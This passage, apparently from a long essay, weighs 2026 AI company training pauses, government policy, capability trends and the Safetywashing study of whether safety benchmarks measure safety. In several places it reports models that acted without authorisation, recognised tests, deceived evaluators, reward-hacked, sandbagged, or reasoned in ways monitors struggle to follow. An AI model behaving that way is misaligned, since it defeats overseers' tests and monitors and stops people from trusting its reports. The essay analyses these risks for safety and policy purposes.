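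| OpenAI, most capable models in September | 11 days | A fix for the fault and further attempts to break the system |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for this version | Further training for later versions |

Most of the halts ended when engineers had finished a list of repairs, which fits the view that the halts were maintenance. Neither company waited for a general solution to the control problem. OpenAI also did not act as though it expected to need less computing power. In the policy newsletter that discussed its August pause, it announced that it had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure.

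The delay to OpenAI's largest run and the cancelled release fit the pattern least well. OpenAI wanted evidence about how the models would behave, which repairing its networks could not have provided. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar step the company took before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It withdrew internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, then used those failures to design new tests.

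Even if these measures are read as maintenance, they can still count as real slowing. Several of the 2026 pauses fit Grace's broad definition of slowing down, which doesn't require a company to intend a delay for its own sake. Moving 150 product engineers to security and other protective work comes close to fitting it too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point on X, where she wrote that pacing is about companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

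Some repairs could delay a company for longer than the pause itself. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors while they run. With the same number of chips, a year of that work would take more than 14 months. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, totaled 25 days. The delay of more than two months is an upper estimate of the effect on progress, because the 20% doesn't apply to all the computing power that training needs, and OpenAI can buy more chips.

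But a company that slows down only after it sees a failure will not slow down for a hidden one. The July and September incidents left records that people could find, and both companies stopped work within days or weeks. A scheming model that behaved well under observation would give them no such signal. The weakness that could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors shows that problems don't always trigger alerts. To slow down and look for hidden dangers, a company would have to stop while everything appeared to be working. The closest example in 2026 was Anthropic's month-long freeze in April.

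### From one company to several

OpenAI paused twice within three months in 2026 and still had a leading model to sell. This shows that a company can pause briefly despite competition, which Bostrom never denied.

The pauses were short enough to fit within the few months' lead that Bostrom estimated, so we can't tell from them what a company would do if pausing meant falling behind. Freedman told Axios that how long companies keep up these efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. The reasons Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pledge suggest that market pressure would be much stronger in a longer pause.

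In the running example, safety research takes 10 years and capabilities research takes 6. If every developer stopped all capabilities work for 25 days a year while safety research continued, capabilities would take about 6.4 years, and safety would still finish more than three and a half years after capabilities. The actual pauses covered only some of the work at individual companies, so their direct effect on the race was even smaller. They could matter more as practice for a longer pause, since a company that has stopped its largest training run before knows which systems to shut down and what the shutdown costs.

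There is much less evidence that companies can slow down together. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer, but neither made its pause conditional on the other's, and they disclosed them at different times. The pauses look like separate responses to a similar problem, and they don't show that either company would pause because the other had promised to. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that Anthropic was still calling for broader pacing of the field.

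Their shared problems make an agreement easier to imagine. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had traced part of the trouble to their reinforcement learning environments and had built similar tools to detect dangerous behaviour. Two developers that have seen the same failure are more likely to agree on what counts as a safe training environment than two that have only read about the danger. In its August post, Anthropic distinguished a company's own decisions from pacing across the whole field, which it said would need verification and coordination with government. It wanted a lawful and effective way of doing this "as soon as possible". Its chief executive and many employees at several companies had publicly asked for much the same, so the field lacked a mechanism more than a stated willingness to use one.

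Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause, which shows that no industry-wide halt was in force. The launch does not show that Anthropic was exploiting the pause, because it had presumably finished training the model before the pause began. Determining whether rivals took advantage would require knowing whether they moved chips to new training runs or brought forward other plans.

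### What governments did

Slowing the whole frontier would almost certainly require governments, and US President Donald Trump opposed it. He told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) also reports that he considers fears about AI overblown. He said the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead.

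In the 2013 race model, a large lead lets the leader take more care, but Trump treated the lead as something that slowing down would waste. Whether he is right depends partly on the size of the lead and the length of the slowdown. A country with a one-year lead could slow down for as long as OpenAI's 25 days and still keep most of its lead, but it could lose the lead entirely in a halt of several years.

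OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House about the delay to Astra, an official told Axios. The federal process for reviewing new models was also voluntary, and its details were not public. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary too, so a company that slows down under it has no guarantee that its competitors will do the same. Illinois has a law on audits, which could reveal whether companies follow their own safety rules but don't make those rules stricter or set a common pace.

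Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reported. If the court agreed, OpenAI would have to delay releases but could continue training, while its rivals could continue to train and release models. A rule that binds only one company creates the competitive problem that made Anthropic drop its pledge.

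OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The company was already paying for such monitoring. A common requirement would impose the cost on its competitors too, which would benefit both OpenAI and safety. It would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage without requiring anyone to agree on a date for a pause.

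The main development between countries was Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September. They agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Sharing information could reduce distrust, especially if each government disclosed incidents it would prefer to hide. But it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and it is a much weaker measure than the inspections of idle data centres that Bostrom described.

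Trump's refusal supports Bostrom's forecast that people will fail to slow AI, at least while this government is in office. It is weaker support for Bostrom's explanation, because only one of Trump's two reasons, competition with China, is the kind of pressure Bostrom had in mind. The other was that the danger is exaggerated, and a leader who believes that has little reason to slow down even without a rival. More evidence of danger might change that leader's mind, but an agreement with China would also require Beijing to take the danger seriously and both governments to trust the inspections.

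## Whether safety research is gaining on capabilities

The companies that paused work in 2026 started again after finishing their repairs. They could hardly have waited for safety research to catch up with capabilities, because nobody knows how to tell when it has. Researchers have several usable measures of what AI systems can do but no comparable measure of how well people can control them, and many tests treated as measures of safety mostly measure capabilities.

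### How fast capabilities are improving

METR, which Amodei suggested as an embedded evaluator, produces the best-known measure, the time horizon. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks while it times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

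To find it, METR fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long it can work alone. When agents complete a task, they usually do it several times faster than people.

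From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated in January that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold a year.

The strongest models have since reached the limit of what those tasks can measure. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for the model, and long tasks are expensive to time. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the two ends of that range are about 16 months of progress apart.

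METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias in the trend that remains untested.

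The same proportional gain in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI systems, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, and the growth since models passed 30 minutes look more impressive.

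Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Its highest score has risen by roughly 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 and beat GPT-6 Astra's record by five points, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A five-point gain takes about four months at the usual rate, but this one came just over two months after Astra's release.

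Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. Epoch's estimates have also changed. Lee gave Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Epoch later put it at 169. A single score also leaves out differences between subjects. Lee reported that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

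#### Evidence from inside the companies

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research there. They concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives their uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

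Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. If that is the real reason, publishing the full evidence would speed up the race. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on.

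OpenAI has published more data on everyday work, and its figures are far below METR's time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such data that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

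OpenAI's figures support Naam more strongly on the horizon's level than on its growth. If METR's curve also describes these tasks, and the two groups of tasks take people about three and six hours, the 50% horizon rose from roughly 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is far below 16 hours, but it implies a doubling about every five months, close to METR's own trend. The 80% horizon, which Naam uses for his argument about growth, would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 17. But those two figures are for tasks much shorter than any in either group, so they are little more than guesses.

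METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which makes them easier than most real work. Both sets of figures still show capabilities rising quickly. Naam's objection is a reason to expect that safety researchers will have more time than the steepest forecasts imply, but it doesn't show that they are using the time well.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence of safety

A capability test is hard to pass by accident, because a model that repairs a piece of software has shown that it can. Safety tests lack this property, as Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, explains in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He wishes AI safety were like car safety, where engineers crash a test car and learn roughly what would happen on the road, and he gives four reasons why it isn't.

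If testers stop catching a model in deception, it may have become honest or better at deceiving them. Karnofsky compares this problem to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while the authorities caught many of his rivals using drugs. More than five years after his last win, an investigation found that he had used drugs throughout his career.

A model that behaves well while people are in charge might behave differently once it could take charge itself. King Lear learned what two of his daughters thought of him only after he had given them his kingdom. As with scheming, developers can't reliably test for this.

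Karnofsky's other two reasons concern the gap between present and future systems. Today's models may be too weak to show the behaviour researchers want to study, much as mice are an imperfect guide to human medicine. And methods that work on systems of about human ability may fail on far more capable ones, which nobody has experience with.

If Amodei is right that today's models are capable enough to study, safety research has gained some ground since Karnofsky wrote. Meanwhile, the Armstrong problem has become more pressing because models have begun to recognise tests.

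Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all models are dangerous, and that every safe model passes the safety test, along with one in five of the dangerous ones. Then 60% of models pass, and a model that passes has an 83% chance of being safe. Now suppose the dangerous models learn to recognise the test, so that nine in ten of them pass. The pass rate rises to 95%, which looks like progress, but no model has become safer, and a model that passes now has only a 53% chance of being safe.

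A better measure would be how often tests catch models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to check its methods this way, and Karnofsky also favours training such models. Researchers could track the catch rate as a percentage from year to year. But they can plant only the faults they have thought of, and a model trained to be deceptive may be easier to catch than one that became deceptive on its own.

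### How the Safetywashing study tested safety benchmarks

A score on a safety test may also rise simply because models are becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how often this happens. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

They began by giving each model a single capability score. They collected the results of several dozen language models on 12 standard benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. Then they rescaled each benchmark so that its average was 0 and its variance was 1. A statistical method called principal component analysis found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its total under those weights:

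capability score of model i = Σ_j (w_j × B_ij)

B_ij is the rescaled result of model i on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight of that benchmark. For the 26 models trained to chat with users, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in results, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others.

Next they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, always counting a higher score as safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation, when no models tie, is

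1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. If the more capable model were always less safe, the correlation would be −100%.

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues compared the capability benchmarks with one another and found an average of about 68%. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation is about as closely tied to capability as another capability benchmark. They treated anything under 40% as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

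| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| It avoids repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Its answers in conversation are good | MT-Bench | 79% |
| It answers very hard science questions | GPQA | 78% |
| Users prefer its answers to another model's | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
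| It treats demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| It resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| It avoids seeking power and doing harm in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | Sycophancy | −67% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that results on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with capability. A developer could improve its results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. Results on sycophancy and weapons knowledge tended to get worse as models became more capable.

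Two benchmarks can seem similar and behave very differently. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it does when doing wrong would help it win. Ren and colleagues found such differences hard to predict, so they distrust verbal arguments about which research helps safety.

#### The same property measured in two ways

Calibration is a clear example of how a measure can mix safety with capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Calibration helps with safety because people need to know when to trust a model.

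Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. In the simplest case, it is the sum of two parts:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, while another is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and since lower is better, the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

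Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure of calibration alone, which is one part of the Brier score, had a correlation of 20%. Researchers can therefore sometimes measure safety separately from capabilities by choosing a better formula.

#### How far the result reaches

Some of the benchmarks are poor stand-ins for the research they are supposed to represent. Researchers use GPQA, a set of science questions, to test whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. A good test would measure how much a supervision method improves the judgement of a person who doesn't know the answers, and a model's GPQA score doesn't measure that. Similarly, Chatbot Arena measures which answers users like, not whether a system would accept being switched off. The study is strong evidence against using these scores as measures of safety, but weaker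 evidence that research on supervision or alignment is really capabilities research.

The models were also small by today's standards. The most capable one in the examples Ren and colleagues published was Mixtral 8x22B, and many of the dangers that worried people in 2026 involved agents that work for hours or days. They left out interpretability and methods for finding hidden faults because those fields had no established benchmarks. A correlation across models doesn't show that capability causes the change. Developers with more computing power may also spend more on safety training, or train harder on what pleases users.

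### Two horses that are partly one

If a safety property improves with capability, part of the apparent progress in safety research comes from progress in capabilities. Ren and colleagues found that capability closely follows the computing power used in training, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. Scores on tests such as TruthfulQA would probably have kept rising even if safety research had stopped.

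A simple formula separates the two contributions. Let C be the rise in capability between one model and the next, g the change in a safety score that usually comes with each point of capability, and R whatever safety research adds. The change in the safety score is then

gC + R

Suppose that C is 5 points. On a test like TruthfulQA, where g might be 2, a rise of 11 points would include 10 from capability and only 1 from safety research. On a test of sycophancy, where g might be −1, an unchanged score would mean that safety research had added 5 points, offsetting the 5 lost as capability grew. These figures are invented, but they show why the change in a score doesn't by itself measure progress in safety research.

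Agar's argument that ordinary progress in AI will solve the control problem holds fairly well for properties with a positive g, since better models make fewer factual mistakes. It fails where g is negative, because models gain weapons knowledge along with general knowledge, and somebody has to remove the weapons knowledge or stop people from getting at it.

A recent experiment by Epoch AI shows how this works outside a question-and-answer test. Its researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model worked out from the fixes how to attack six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The same ability could help defenders find such flaws first. But once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, as a company can with a model it runs itself.

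A negative g need not be permanent. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced both sycophancy and jailbreaks in small models. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should leave the problems that bigger models will solve anyway and choose those that will remain or get worse, which fits Bostrom's strategy of speeding up protective work. Adding staff to raise a score that was going to rise anyway does little for safety and may even speed up capabilities, since a model that gives more accurate answers is also a better product.

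Superintelligence might be safe only if it is honest, obeys instructions, resists misuse and does all this when nobody is watching. Safety research would then have to achieve all four to finish the race, since success on three would not make up for failure on the fourth. An average safety score could therefore be excellent while the most important property fell further behind capabilities.

### Signs for and against catching up

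There is no common measure of whether safety research is gaining ground, so people have to rely on partial signs. The most encouraging is a rise in effort. OpenAI reports that the workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its main research areas. The company hired people and moved others into this work, and growth picked up after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

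This is OpenAI's own count. It covers effort rather than results and doesn't show what share of staff or computing power went to safety. Under the square-root rule, 77% more work makes research about 33% faster. In the running example, where safety needs 10 years and capabilities 6, safety has to become 67% faster relative to capabilities.

Comparing this with METR's finding gives a sense of scale, although the figures come from different companies. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities research and safety research gained only the extra staff, safety would take 7.5 years and capabilities 3, so the delay would grow from 4 years to 4.5. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, safety would take just under 3.8 years and finish about nine months after capabilities. Closing the gap therefore depends much more on how much AI speeds up safety research than on hiring at the rate OpenAI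 reported.

METR's newest results give some reason to think AI helps safety research less than capabilities research. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

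Designing evaluations and judging arguments that no experiment can settle are both central to safety research. But capabilities researchers also need judgement, for instance to choose a new direction. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. Weak judgement would slow both kinds of research, and would favour capabilities only if safety research depends on judgement more.

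Good behaviour in one model evidently doesn't guarantee it in the next, even when the same company trains both. GPT-6 Astra never cheated in OpenAI's hacking test, but OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for being more deceptive. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz calls the next version extremely intelligent but warns of reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), though this is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement.

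Astra's perfect result is also harder to interpret than it looks. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second AI can check it for plans to cheat, but OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. If monitors can follow less of it, they have less evidence that Astra avoided cheating for the right reasons, which is Karnofsky's Armstrong problem again.

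Anthropic's own risk ratings come closest to comparing safety research with capabilities, because a model's danger depends on both what it can do and how well its developer can control it. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Taken at face value, the change means that capabilities grew faster than the company's ability to make them safe. But a developer may also raise its rating because it has learned more about its models and become more cautious, even if the danger hasn't changed, and neither label corresponds to a specific probability. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a low rating, so a rise is more credible than a fall would be.

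People inside the leading companies don't claim that safety has caught up. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Fortune reports that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep up with other capabilities if RSI happened.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes Jakub Pachocki's view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His opinion deserves some weight because he knows more about unreleased models than any outsider, and his company has a lot to lose from slowing down. He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry establishes shared safety standards.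 Writing those standards would require developers to agree on what counts as a sufficient degree, and on a test that a model can't pass through capability alone.
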